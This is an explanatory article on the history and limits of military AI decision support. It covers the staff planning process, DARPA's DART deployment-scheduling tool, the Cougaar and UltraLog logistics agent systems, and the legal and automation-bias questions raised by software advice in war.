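# AI for military decision support: DARPA planning tools, cognitive computing and the limits of automated judgement in war

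## What military decision support is and who is meant to decide

A military decision support system is software that gathers data and offers analysis, options or recommendations to a person who decides. Armed forces use such systems to schedule the movement of troops and supplies, to draft and compare plans, to estimate what an opponent will do, and to pick out possible targets. The commander or staff officer who receives the advice keeps the authority to accept, change or refuse it. In a post on X in March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, stated the official position: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

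*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees, branching sequences of questions and answers that specialists wrote by hand. With machine learning, developers instead train a model to pick up patterns from large amounts of data. A current system may combine several models, with one recognising vehicles in drone footage, another sorting intercepted messages and a third drafting the briefing.

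Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found no clear definition of AI-based decision support systems in the literature, so *Beyond Targeting*, their paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these systems by six functions.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Collects and links incoming data in one continuously updated store | Sensor reports, imagery, weather, supply returns, military chat |
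| Generate | Draws out what a particular user needs for a particular job | Warns a logistics planner which units will soon run short of ammunition |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer's dashboard |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow from a decision | Formats an order and sends it to the right unit |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture, filtered by clearance | A version for an allied headquarters with secret material removed |
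| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Passes target assignments to the Army's artillery control software, so that nobody retypes them |

A decision support system can take in nearly anything a headquarters can collect. Its outputs are more varied than the word "support" suggests. Displays, warnings and ranked suggestions give a person something to consider, whereas a formatted order goes straight to a unit that will carry it out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a system to perform all six functions. Many older planning tools performed only one or two, but they were still decision support because they provided advice to someone who then decided.

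### The staff process

Commanders of large units plan with their staffs. In the US Army, these staffs follow the military decision-making process, which *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes as a systematic way of applying doctrine and critical thinking so that commanders can decide effectively. An older Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, covers the steps in order, from receipt of the mission to the operations order.

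The staff first work out what higher headquarters wants, what forces and time they have, and how the terrain and the enemy limit their options. They then draft courses of action, which are candidate plans stating who does what, where, when and why. They wargame each candidate by playing out the enemy's likely reply to each move, and then compare the candidates. The commander chooses one, and the staff turn the choice into orders. The reasoning behind the choice is traditionally called the commander's estimate. According to NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, each step of the estimate must be justified by the step before. That is a demanding standard for software, because a commander who takes one step from a machine needs to see what justifies it.

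Mistakes made early also carry through to the end. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out that staffs build their plans around a forecast of the enemy's course of action, so a poor forecast can cause a well-made plan to fail. They propose a design for a system that uses AI throughout the planning sequence, including a language model that interprets the operational plan and separate wargaming models for different levels of command. They note that there is little public evidence on how well complete systems of this kind perform.

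Planning continues after the order is issued. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), which covers large-scale combat, quotes the Army's description of a plan as "an interim product". In the divisions it describes, one group of officers controls the current fight while a second prepares the next and a third plans the one after that. Their daily meetings repeat the planning steps on a smaller scale. Officers re-examine the situation in a morning update, draft options in a working group, get approval at a briefing and send out short supplementary orders. In another meeting, they assess progress and pass changes back to the planners.

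Staffs often draft and test alternative plans badly, which is part of the case for software. Harrell reports that divisions in exercises tend to combine drafting and testing in one meeting, although testing requires finished drafts. In *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025), Brender, a retired major who has taught the process, describes staffs used to producing the one plan their commander has already directed, "with two throwaways" added as a formality. Software that drafts real alternatives in minutes could change that habit, but staffs could equally use it to produce the throwaways faster.

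### One battalion, one road

A small case shows where software could help. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls watching an airborne infantry battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, rehearse a night attack on a built-up area at Hohenfels in Germany. The plan sent four companies down the same route. At the end of the rehearsal, one company commander asked what order they would march in, and the senior officers realised nobody had decided.

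If the battalion had a decision support system, it could at least inform the officers. Given the plan, the road network and the companies' positions, it could warn them that four columns would reach the same stretch of road in the same half hour. The officers would still have to work out how to avoid the congestion.

The program could also recommend a plan. It might produce three orders of march and rank them by arrival time and by how long each column would be exposed. The quality of that advice depends on what goes into the ranking. CSET, in a separate report on AI and operational decisions, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. By that distinction, driving time over a known road is easier to predict than whether the enemy has set an ambush there, and a single score that combines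 the two hides the difference in reliability.

Finally, the software could act. Once the battalion commander picks an order of march, the program could send each company its start time. If a truck then broke down on the road, the program could work out new times and send those too. A setting in the software determines whether a person must approve the new times before they are sent, and therefore whether anyone has decided on them.

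Even software that only informs the commander has some influence on the decision. If the map shows only roads that can carry trucks, the commander may never think of using a footpath. Wood and colleagues raise this as a general problem with decision support, citing psychological research on framing, or how the presentation of a choice affects what people choose. They place the software's main contribution in the early part of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. The system has therefore done much of the observing and orienting before the commander decides.

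### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers also use the word "loop" to describe how much control a person has over a machine's actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or supervising.

These phrases fit single actions better than whole systems. The battalion's software might need approval for the order of march, adjust start times while an officer watches, and reorder fuel without supervision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give real examples. The Maven Smart System, the US forces' best-known targeting software, sends fire orders to artillery units once a human approves them, which puts a human in the loop. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the US military deployed in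 the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activate that mode. An operator who can still halt an engagement is on the loop. But if the missile is seconds away, the operator may have no time to judge whether to halt the engagement, and being on the loop then differs little from being out of it.

Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode come close to what most people mean by an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after activation. Wood and colleagues treat decision support separately because a criticism of one kind of system will not always apply to another. US defence writers draw a similar line between "autonomy at rest", in planning software, and "autonomy in motion", in robots and vehicles. The dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether a machine may apply force when no person has chosen the target.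 With decision support, a person does choose, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not settle how much of that choice is left once software has found the target, described it and ranked it first.

### What the law asks of the person who decides

The law of war is one reason to want a person involved in these decisions. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out three rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to strike only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule of precautions requires those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take feasible steps to spare civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts all three principles.

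None of the three can be settled by looking up an answer. Suppose the battalion wants artillery to destroy a bridge to stop enemy reinforcements from crossing. A bridge is ordinarily a civilian object. It becomes a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time, so its status can change within days. If the bridge also carries the road to a town's hospital, someone must weigh the delay to the enemy against the harm to patients. Precautions also require checking whether the information is current, whether fewer people would be on the bridge at night, and whether there is time for a warning.

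Software can help with much of this by counting the traffic, estimating the blast and flagging that the last photograph is four days old. Proportionality is harder because the law supplies no common unit for military advantage and civilian lives. Someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other, either the commander, who can see the circumstances, or a programmer working months earlier without that knowledge. Legal judgement also starts well before anyone picks a target. According to the *Military Dictionary*, an unofficial copy of US military terms, planners reviewing any course of action should ask whether it is proportional, worth the cost and consistent with the law of war.

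Putting a person in charge does not ensure good judgement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 airstrike on the Kunduz hospital in Afghanistan as failures of the existing process, despite its large staffs and elaborate checks. Advice from a machine adds further sources of error. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Training officers to distrust the software may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add a form of automation bias that is especially relevant to military staffs, in which officers stop cross-checking reports because they assume the system has already done it, and so give genuine approval without the checks that used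 to support it.

### "Cognitive computing"

Some makers of military decision support call their products "cognitive computing". The label covers software meant to imitate human reasoning and work as a partner to people, but those who use the term have never agreed on much beyond that. In *Cognitive Computing* (2015), Gutierrez-Garcia and López-Neri collected definitions from the research literature. These included a discipline linking neurobiology with AI, an effort to build hardware with the low power and small volume of a brain, and a new way of handling enormous amounts of data. They traced the original term, "cognitive computation", to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1995.

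Some researchers aimed to copy the brain itself. In *Communications of the ACM*, Modha and five co-authors (2011) proposed combining neuroscience, supercomputing and nanotechnology to search for "the brain's core algorithms". Chips from this line of work imitate nerve cells. Gutierrez-Garcia and López-Neri describe one core with 256 artificial neurons and 262,144 connections.

Brachman and Lemnios ran the computing office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, when they wrote *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (2002). They wanted "systems that know what they're doing", meaning programs able to learn from experience, explain their actions and cope with surprise. One of their examples was a "commander's associate", a lasting software partner that would anticipate a battlefield commander's needs and take over administrative work. They described this as a research goal and asked computer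 scientists for ideas on how to reach it.

The term "cognitive computing" describes an ambition more than a technique. Its commercial sense took hold after IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A working group with members from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations complained in KMWorld's *Cognitive computing* that "everyone talks about it, but no one can define it". Under the group's definition, a system should be adaptive, interactive, able to remember earlier exchanges, and aware of context. An ordinary chatbot of 2026 with access to a user's files would meet most of these criteria, but hardly anyone would call it cognitive computing.

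The label also does not settle who decides. In *Cognitive computing versus AI*, IBM's writers Schneider and Smalley say that cognitive computing informs human decisions rather than replacing them, though they concede that its exact parameters are "not strictly defined". The working group, which had IBM's support, allowed that a cognitive system might act almost autonomously on many problems. In *Military & DOD*, Cougaar Software, a contractor whose technology descends from DARPA research, advertises software agents that "emulate human cognitive processes" to support military planners and can also initiate actions. An agent that initiates actions without asking would fit the working group's definition but not IBM's.

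## The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool: scheduling a deployment in the 1991 Gulf War

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year plan to spend $1 billion on faster computers and on software that could interpret images, understand speech and apply expert knowledge. According to National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, about 60 per cent of the money went to industry, and DARPA tied the research to three military projects: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and a battle management system for the Navy. DARPA's managers wanted to measure what the investment was worth. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, they could not do this with an assistant promised for "some time in the future", so each project needed a target date and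 milestones.

The Navy project came closest to what people now call decision support. DARPA wanted software that would help the staff of an aircraft carrier group interpret incomplete reports, estimate what the enemy intended and weigh possible responses.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded by California computer scientists worried about nuclear war, objected soon after the announcement. It argued that any computer system may act wrongly in a situation its designers did not foresee. War constantly produces such situations, and no exercise resembles a real war closely enough to expose them beforehand. The group believed AI did not remove this limit, so commanders should not rely on it for decisions that could have devastating consequences. It also feared that talk of intelligent machines would give politicians and the public a false sense of security.

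The initiative never properly tested that objection because it did not deliver the reasoning machines it had promised. Contractors struggled to meet their milestones, and DARPA cut its AI funding in the late 1980s. War on the Rocks puts the initiative's total spending at over $1 billion by 1993, "before its eventual collapse". The military AI success that people cite most often from the period had a more modest purpose, which was to work out whether the available ships could carry an army's equipment in time.

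### The plan as a database

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began moving a large force to Saudi Arabia. US Transportation Command, the headquarters that runs long-distance military transport, needed a better way to plan the move. DARPA paid Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a Massachusetts research company, and several partners to build the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) gives the fullest account of how it worked.

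A US deployment plan is built around a table called time-phased force and deployment data. Each row, or "movement requirement", covers a unit, a batch of cargo or a group of passengers. It gives the weight and type of the load, the places it will pass through and five dates: when it will be ready at its home base, when it can start loading at the port of departure, the earliest and latest days it may reach the port of arrival, and the day it must reach its destination. Planners count the days from C-day, when the deployment begins. A medium-sized plan had about 7,000 rows and a large one 40,000.

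Before DART, planners worked on this table through a slow mainframe system. If they tested a plan in a simulation, days could pass before they could act on the results. Berliner and colleagues complain that creating or changing the data could "take longer than the crisis" for which the military needed the plan.

DART copied the table onto a desktop workstation, sometimes from magnetic tape. A planner could then select rows, such as everything leaving one port after day 10. Each row appeared as a line across a calendar, with coloured markers for the dates and a green or blue line for travel by sea or air. Ready-made searches found common mistakes, including dates in the wrong order, more passengers than a unit's authorised strength, and cargo marked to go by air but too big for an aircraft.

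Planners could also group rows into a "force module", such as a brigade with its supply and medical units. They could add or remove units, copy the module into another plan, or call up its rows and reset all their loading dates with a single command. DART graphed the module's daily deliveries, and planners could enter a daily limit to see when deliveries exceeded it.

### Testing whether the plan would work

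To test a plan, the planner first entered the number of ships and aircraft, the days they became available, their speeds and capacities, how much cargo each port could handle, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. Before any simulation ran, one set of graphs compared the total transport capacity with the total requirement.

The planner then chose one of two simulators. RAPIDSIM, which the military already used, took the rows in order of priority, mainly by latest arrival date. For each row, it compared the fastest free ship with any partly loaded ship bound for the same port, put as much cargo as possible on whichever would arrive sooner, and then moved on to the remaining cargo. The procedure is quick and easy to follow, but it handles one requirement at a time and does not search for the best overall schedule.

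The second simulator, the Prototype Feasibility Estimator, simulated the deployment day by day and had a rule for when a ship should stop waiting for more cargo. In Berliner and colleagues' example, a ship sails during its first two days of loading only if it is at least 98 per cent full. The threshold drops to 75 per cent on day three and 37.5 per cent on day four, so a ship that was two-thirds full would wait until day four. The planner could change the setting to control how long ships waited for a fuller load.

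Both simulators worked on a copy of the data and could not alter the real plan. Any change to it had to go through the editor, where the planner could undo recent changes. In the terms used earlier for the battalion at Hohenfels, DART informed its users. It showed them that a unit would be late, and they had to work out how to fix the problem.

### A small deployment, worked through

Suppose three units must go by sea from Bremerhaven in Germany to Dammam in Saudi Arabia. All the figures are invented. Each unit has its own ship of the right size. Loading takes two days, and the voyage takes 14 days at 20 knots. Dammam can unload 4,000 tons a day for this force.

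The tanks and the artillery are ready to load on day 2, so their ships sail on day 4 and arrive on day 18. The engineers are ready on day 4 and arrive on day 20. If the planner looks only at when the ships arrive, every unit is at least two days early.

On day 18 two ships bring in 20,000 tons, which the port needs five days to unload. RAPIDSIM did not apply a daily tonnage limit at seaports, so a planner had to look at a separate graph that compared port capacity with the plan's requirements. If the port unloads the tanks first, the last of them come ashore on day 20, the artillery on day 22 and the engineers on day 23, so the plan works with no days to spare.

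Then a rail delay in Germany holds up the tanks for three days. Their ship now sails on day 7 and arrives on day 21. The other two units get through the port sooner, but the tanks are not all ashore until day 23, three days after the commander needs them.

| Unit | Cargo (tons) | Needed ashore by | Original plan | Tanks delayed | Replan with a fast ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 12,000 | Day 20 | Day 20 | Day 23 | Day 19 |
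| Artillery | 8,000 | Day 22 | Day 22 | Day 19 | Day 21 |
| Engineers | 4,000 | Day 23 | Day 23 | Day 20 | Day 22 |

The planner enters the new loading date, replaces the tanks' original ship with a 28-knot one, and reruns the simulation. The fast ship makes the voyage in ten days and arrives on day 17. The tanks are ashore by day 19, and the other two units still meet their dates.

But if the fast ship was due to carry ammunition for another division, that ammunition will now be late. Another run would show how late, and which other dates slipped. Whether the tanks matter more than the ammunition depends on what the commander means to do with each, and the deployment data does not include that.

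The answer also depends on the data, and some of DART's data was poor. Berliner and colleagues list 20 knots as the default speed for a new type of aircraft, and note that the field for an aircraft's daily flying time appeared to accept values above 24 hours. A planner would probably notice that 20 knots, the speed of a cargo ship, was wrong for an aircraft. Missing information was more dangerous. If a row had no port listed, the simulators could fill in a default one. If the Prototype Feasibility Estimator could not determine whether a unit should travel by air or sea, it could leave the unit out and list it in a separate report. A planner who skipped that report might approve a schedule that worked only because it left out part of the force.

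### Eight weeks to a prototype

DARPA had been preparing for such a project before the crisis. It had paid the MITRE Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University to study whether AI planning was feasible. A military exercise in November 1989, Proud Eagle, had also exposed bottlenecks in the existing systems. In May 1990 Major Stephen Cross, an Air Force officer at DARPA, proposed a research effort on crisis planning. DART began as a testbed for ideas from that effort.

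The deployment to Saudi Arabia turned the testbed into an urgent project, and the developers produced a working prototype in about eight weeks. According to the reference list that Berliner and colleagues provide, Transportation Command issued its concept of operations on 30 October 1990 and a functional specification on 10 November. The first user's manual and the first test report are both dated 16 November. Planners at Transportation Command and US European Command used the software that winter.

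The team could work so quickly because it had little to invent. It used commercial workstations and an Oracle database, and it adapted an existing simulator. Planners tried each version and reported faults and requests, which the developers addressed in the next. This probably mattered as much as any advance in AI. By December 1992 the developers had still not added the most ambitious function, which would have generated a full deployment plan from a short list of major forces.

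How much of DART counts as AI is debatable. Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, credit AI research with "major contributions" to DART. They were the president and president-elect of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and were proposing a research agenda for ARPA (DARPA's name at the time) to fund. Berliner and colleagues attribute the benefits for planners mainly to modern workstations, a relational database, a graphical display and tools that worked together.

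### Did DART repay 30 years of AI research?

Much of DART's fame comes from the claim, as usually stated, that by 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous 30 years.

An early version of the claim that DART recouped ARPA's spending on AI appears in the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, published in August 1994 (Charles, 1995, *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*). According to its summary, DART solved "the logistical nightmare" of moving US forces to the Saudi desert, and this one application "reportedly more than offset" all the money ARPA had put into AI research in 30 years. The summary gives no source for that report, no figure for the saving and no method for calculating it.

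Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, gives a stronger version of the claim, citing the Commerce Department for the statement that DART "paid back all US government investment" in AI and knowledge-based systems over 30 years. The earlier version was qualified with "reportedly" and covered only one agency's spending.

Only the spending can be roughly checked. The yearly figures in the National Academies Press history add up to about $735 million in DARPA funding for AI between 1984 and 1988. To repay those five years alone, DART would have had to save that much by August 1994, less than four years after planners first used it. But the same Commerce Department summary puts the savings from the best AI systems at "millions of dollars a year".

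DART may still have saved a very large sum, because a deployment on that scale ties up ships and aircraft that are expensive to charter and run. Measuring the saving would require an estimate of what the same move would have cost with the old tools, and neither the Commerce Department's summary nor Tate gives one. DART also arrived months after the deployment had begun, and the Commerce Department describes its task as scheduling transport from Europe, which leaves out everything that came directly from the United States.

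The deployment also ran into trouble after the cargo landed. Government Executive's *Logistics Lessons* (2003) describes equipment piling up in warehouses and desert outposts, which came to symbolise the logistics failures of the war. DART scheduled the journey but did not track individual containers on the ground, so the pile-ups do not show that it failed. However, they make the claim that it "solved the logistical nightmare" hard to accept. The evidence supports the narrower claim that DART let planners test and revise deployment plans much faster than before. The repayment story should be treated as an unverified estimate that first circulated while AI researchers were trying to protect their budgets. The Commerce Department's own summary warned against cuts in military funding for AI.

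### From DART to Artiv

DART was the first demonstration project of the ARPA-Rome Planning Initiative, a joint effort by DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. Tate says the initiative ran from 1989 to 1998 and had a budget of about $66 million over three phases. It brought university and company researchers together with military planners. The researchers first tried combining their separate tools, then built demonstrations around a military problem, and passed on the most successful results for use in the field.

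One product of the initiative, the Joint Assistant for Development and Execution (JADE), took on the job that DART's developers had left unfinished. JADE helped planners create a deployment plan by reusing old ones, a technique that AI researchers call case-based reasoning. A planner could drag a force module from an earlier operation onto a destination on a map. JADE then checked the module against the new mission and prompted the planner to fix whatever no longer fitted. JADE was still a prototype in 1999, and the military later built it into its main command and control system. Meanwhile, DARPA had begun the Advanced Logistics Project in 1996 to automate the whole supply chain.

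Unlike DART, JADE supplied a first draft of the plan. This saved time, but the planner started from someone else's assumptions. For example, a force module from a campaign in a country with large modern ports might include equipment that a smaller port could not unload. JADE could detect the problem only if its knowledge base held the right facts about the smaller port.

A more recent tool, Artiv, plans military air transport. Air Mobility Command, the Air Force's transport arm, was testing it in early 2024. In Defense One's *Can AI reduce Air Force logistics planning from days to minutes?*, Scott Stapp of DEFCON AI, which makes Artiv, says that planners work at whiteboards for several days and that his software cuts the job to 20 or 30 minutes. Users choose either the cheapest plan or the one with the fewest delayed loads. If an enemy attack closes a base or an aircraft breaks down, they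 can compare new plans before committing to one.

Berliner and colleagues made almost the same claim in 1992, writing that DART had cut the time between testing and changing a plan from days to minutes. The comparison is loose because the two tools do different jobs, but more than 30 years after DART, part of the US military was apparently still planning complicated movements by hand. The commander's staff at Air Mobility Command seemed aware that software alone would not fix this. Colonel Bradley Rueter told Defense One that the command's new planning tools would "hinge upon organizational change within the headquarters".

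Artiv's core is also less novel than its marketing might suggest. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that it uses conventional mathematical optimisation to calculate the best combination of aircraft, crews, routes and bases. Optimisation compares whole schedules, unlike RAPIDSIM's rule for choosing the next ship. Artiv used no language model, because such models need a lot of data and computing power. The program uses AI only afterwards, in a separate part that applies game theory and intelligence data to estimate how an enemy might disrupt the network.

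### Why scheduling raised few objections

DART's users could usually find a mistake before it did any harm, whereas critics of Strategic Computing worried about machines making irreversible decisions in situations nobody had foreseen. If the software put too much cargo on a ship, a planner could compare the load with the ship's capacity, and the dock crew would discover the error if the planner missed it. Most of the quantities were physical, such as tonnage, distance and speed. Planners also had hours or days to check a result, while the crew of an air defence battery may have seconds.

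The tool scheduled shipments and did not choose targets. The law of war's rules on distinction and proportionality apply to attacks, so they did not cover its schedules. A bad schedule would mostly have hurt the side that used it, which gave the military a strong reason to find the errors.

Scheduling still involves choices about people's lives. A plan that loads tanks before field hospitals gives the commander more firepower in the first week and leaves the wounded with less care. DART's simulators followed the latest arrival dates in the table, so whoever set those dates had already made the choice. The software could make such a choice harder to notice, because the planner saw it as a date in the table.

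Enemy action makes the problem harder. In the Pacific, where the Air Force hopes to use Artiv, an opponent may attack supply aircraft and their bases. The best route then depends on the opponent's actions as well as on flying times. Someone must also decide how much danger to aircrews is acceptable for an earlier delivery, and choosing between the cheapest plan and the fastest one does not settle this.

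## Cougaar: software agents for logistics and the case made for cognitive computing

DART could show planners that a unit would arrive late, but they had to find the remedy themselves. DARPA's Advanced Logistics Project, begun in 1996, aimed to automate part of the remedy. *The DARPA advanced logistics project* (Adal and Pigaty, 2003) puts its cost at $80 million.

The project grew out of the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Agent Applications in Defense Logistics* (Carrico and Greaves, 2007), "overwhelming mass" had by then become the American supply strategy, and the military set out to replace it in the following years. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2004/2005 Biennial Budget Estimates* (2003) describe the goal as one system in which operations staff, logistics planners, Transportation Command and the agency could work on the same plan, so that support would arrive "in hours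 or days versus weeks".

The contractors, led by BBN, divided the plan among many small programs called agents, each representing one organisation, such as a battalion or a supply depot. They did this because a single program would have struggled to model so many different items and keep up with every change. They called the framework the Cognitive Agent Architecture, or Cougaar.

### How the agents build a plan

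Christopher Matthews helped build a planning tool with Cougaar at an Army research centre in New Jersey. Matthews (2004) explains in *An Exposé of Autonomous Agents in Command and Control Planning* that each agent has two main parts. Its "blackboard" handles the agent's messages and stores its share of the plan, which no single computer holds in full. Its "plugins" are pieces of code with the rules for particular jobs, such as handling a refuelling request. A plugin runs when a relevant item appears on the blackboard, then posts its result there, which may set off another plugin.

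Agents pass work to each other as tasks, which state who must do what, where and when. In Matthews's example, a transport company must deliver 6,000 gallons of fuel to a tank company at 16:00, five days into an operation. An agent that receives a task can expand it into subtasks or allocate it to an asset, such as a truck, or to another agent. Some agents are linked as superior and subordinate, others as customer and provider. An agent that needs a new provider can search a directory of services, which Belagodu and Kandula (2005), in *A Critical Study of COUGAAR Agent Architecture*, compare to the yellow pages.

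Results then travel back along the same links. For each allocation, Cougaar tracks an estimated, a reported and an observed result. When circumstances change and the estimate no longer holds, the affected agents revise their part of the plan.

### Fuel for a battalion

Suppose a tank battalion has three companies, and each needs 6,000 gallons of fuel by 16:00. The battalion's support company has six tanker trucks that carry 3,000 gallons each. The figures are invented.

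The battalion's agent calculates the fuel requirement from the movement plan and sends three delivery tasks to the support company's agent. That agent expands each task into driving to a depot, loading and delivering. It allocates two trucks to each tank company and sends a request to the northern depot's agent, which reserves 18,000 gallons. The trucks will leave at 10:00 and deliver the fuel by 14:00. This estimate goes back to the battalion's agent, and the plan has two hours to spare.

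At 09:00 an attack destroys the northern depot. The reservation fails, so the support company's agent looks for another source. The southern depot has enough fuel, but collecting and delivering it takes eight hours, so it would arrive at 17:00 at the earliest. A neighbouring battalion has two loaded trucks that could reach one of the tank companies by noon. The revised plan sends them to that company and four other trucks south to collect fuel for the other two. The battalion's agent receives the new times and warns the staff that two deliveries will be an hour late. The plans for food and ammunition change only if they relied on the same trucks.

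With DART, a planner would have had to make these changes by hand, whereas here the software has revised the plan before anyone asked. But the borrowed trucks were carrying fuel for the neighbouring battalion, so either a person must approve the loan or a plugin must contain a rule about when one unit's need outranks another's. Matthews notes that Cougaar leaves its users to define how to score the results of an allocation. Whoever sets the scores decides in advance whether serving one company on time is better than serving three slightly late.

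Two developers with no experience of agents began work on Matthews's own tool in 2002 and soon narrowed its scope to fuel. Their prototype could import a plan of manoeuvre, estimate its fuel needs, schedule deliveries and alert planners to a shortfall. It replanned automatically when the developers simulated truck breakdowns during the operation, but they ran out of time to let users trigger replanning themselves.

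### UltraLog and the test of survival

Spreading a plan across many computers prevents an enemy from destroying it by hitting one of them, but it also creates many more connections that can fail. In *Extending the limits of DMAS survivability* (2004), Brinn, Berliner and colleagues conceded that such systems had typically been unreliable "even in well-controlled environments".

DARPA responded with a second programme, UltraLog, which had a planned budget of about $90 million over four years. DARPA's *Ultra Log* (2000), the notice inviting proposals, called for a prototype with more than 1,000 agents that could support 180 days of a major regional war while under physical and electronic attack. Outside teams would try to break it. DARPA was also willing to consider proposals for hostile agents that would infiltrate and disrupt the system.

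In *Survivability of a Distributed Multi-Agent Application*, Gnanasambandam, Lee and colleagues define a system as survivable if it keeps at least *x* per cent of its capabilities and *y* per cent of its performance after losing *z* per cent of its infrastructure. UltraLog's target was to keep 80 per cent of capabilities and 70 per cent of performance after losing up to 45 per cent of its computing and communications infrastructure.

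The system needed to degrade gradually instead of collapsing. *A Framework to Control Emergent Survivability of Multi Agent Systems* (Helsinger, Kleinmann and Brinn, 2004) describes layers of control that monitored individual agents, computers, groups of agents and the whole network. Each agent could have a "playbook" of rules. One rule might switch it to a different operating mode when its processor was overloaded and its planning was falling behind. Other services replaced lost agents, moved work to less busy machines or dropped some of it. By 2004 the prototype had more than 1,092 agents on over 85 machines, and its plan for a 180-day deployment contained more than 250,000 elements.

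The developers combined many measurements into one survivability score. In the parts that covered transport and supply, the near-term plan had a weight of 0.85 and the later plan 0.15. Losing half of the near-term transport plan would remove 42.5 per cent of the marks for that item, compared with 7.5 per cent for losing half of the later plan. This weighting makes sense if the system has time to rebuild the later plan. But the score is an average, so it can hide which units go short. A small delay for every unit might produce a similar score to a complete failure to supply one field hospital.

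Helsinger and colleagues, who developed the system, concluded that their logistics application "can survive in chaotic environments". They do not state in their abstract whether it met the 45, 20 and 30 per cent targets. UltraLog showed that a very large network of agents could produce a detailed logistics plan, but because the deployment was simulated, it could not show whether real units would have received what they needed.

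In a term paper at the University of Texas at Dallas, Belagodu and Kandula identified two weaknesses in the underlying framework. If each agent reacts to an attack alone, its local repair may make the overall plan worse. UltraLog's higher layers of control partly fixed this, but coordination depends on a network that may itself be under attack. The framework also left application developers to keep different blackboards consistent. In the fuel example, the battalion's screen might still show a 14:00 delivery after the support company's agent had changed it to 17:00. A commander who looked before the screen updated could issue orders based on the old time.

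DARPA stopped funding the work in 2004. After Hurricane Katrina, *Darpa's Crisis Code* (2005) complained that the software was not in wider use and quoted a former programmer who put its cost at a "quarter billion", but the announced budgets of the two programmes total about $170 million. The Defense Logistics Agency, DARPA's partner, found some smaller uses for the technology. It budgeted about $6.5 million in 2002 and 2003 for agents that would negotiate over food and medical supplies, and budgeted nothing further for that project.

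Fast replanning also depends on knowing what people will need. The Defense Logistics Agency reports that it plans demand adequately for about 60 per cent of items, overestimates it for 20 per cent and underestimates it for 20 per cent. An agent that starts with a wrong estimate will only deliver the wrong amount faster. DARPA (2019) announced another logistics programme, LogX, with largely the same aims as in 1996, which were to track supplies in real time, predict problems and make the system more resilient.

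### Learning assistants in the command post

Cougaar's agents relied mainly on rules that developers had written. DARPA also funded Personalized Assistants that Learn (PAL), a programme for software that could learn from its users. According to DARPA's *Personal Assistant That Learns (PAL)*, its aims included better military decisions, smaller staffs and more mobile, less vulnerable command centres. One PAL project, RADAR, helped users handle large volumes of e-mail in a crisis. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that RADAR had to learn during normal use and work for people with no special training.

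The part of PAL that reached command posts learned routine computer tasks by demonstration. A user did a task once, and the software turned the steps into a procedure it could rerun with different details. The Army added the software to Command Post of the Future, a command system that combines several streams of data in one display.

Suppose an officer spends half an hour each morning copying reports of roadside bombs onto a map. After one demonstration, the software could do the same for any date or district. This would save time, but if the officer left out unconfirmed reports during the demonstration, the software might leave them out every day. Colleagues who saw only the finished map might then assume that a road with no bombs marked on it was safe.

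PAL also led to the company Siri, which Apple later bought for its voice assistant. The military product automated an officer's repeated steps. This was useful but more modest than the "commander's associate" that Brachman and Lemnios had imagined in 2002, which would anticipate what a commander needed.

### Carrico's case for cognitive computing

Todd Carrico managed both the Advanced Logistics Project and UltraLog at DARPA. In 2001 he founded Cougaar Software to turn the research into a product, which the company named ActiveEdge. Cougaar Software's *Our History* describes the aim as moving Cougaar from level 5 (tested in realistic conditions) to level 9 (proven in operations) on the government's technology readiness scale.

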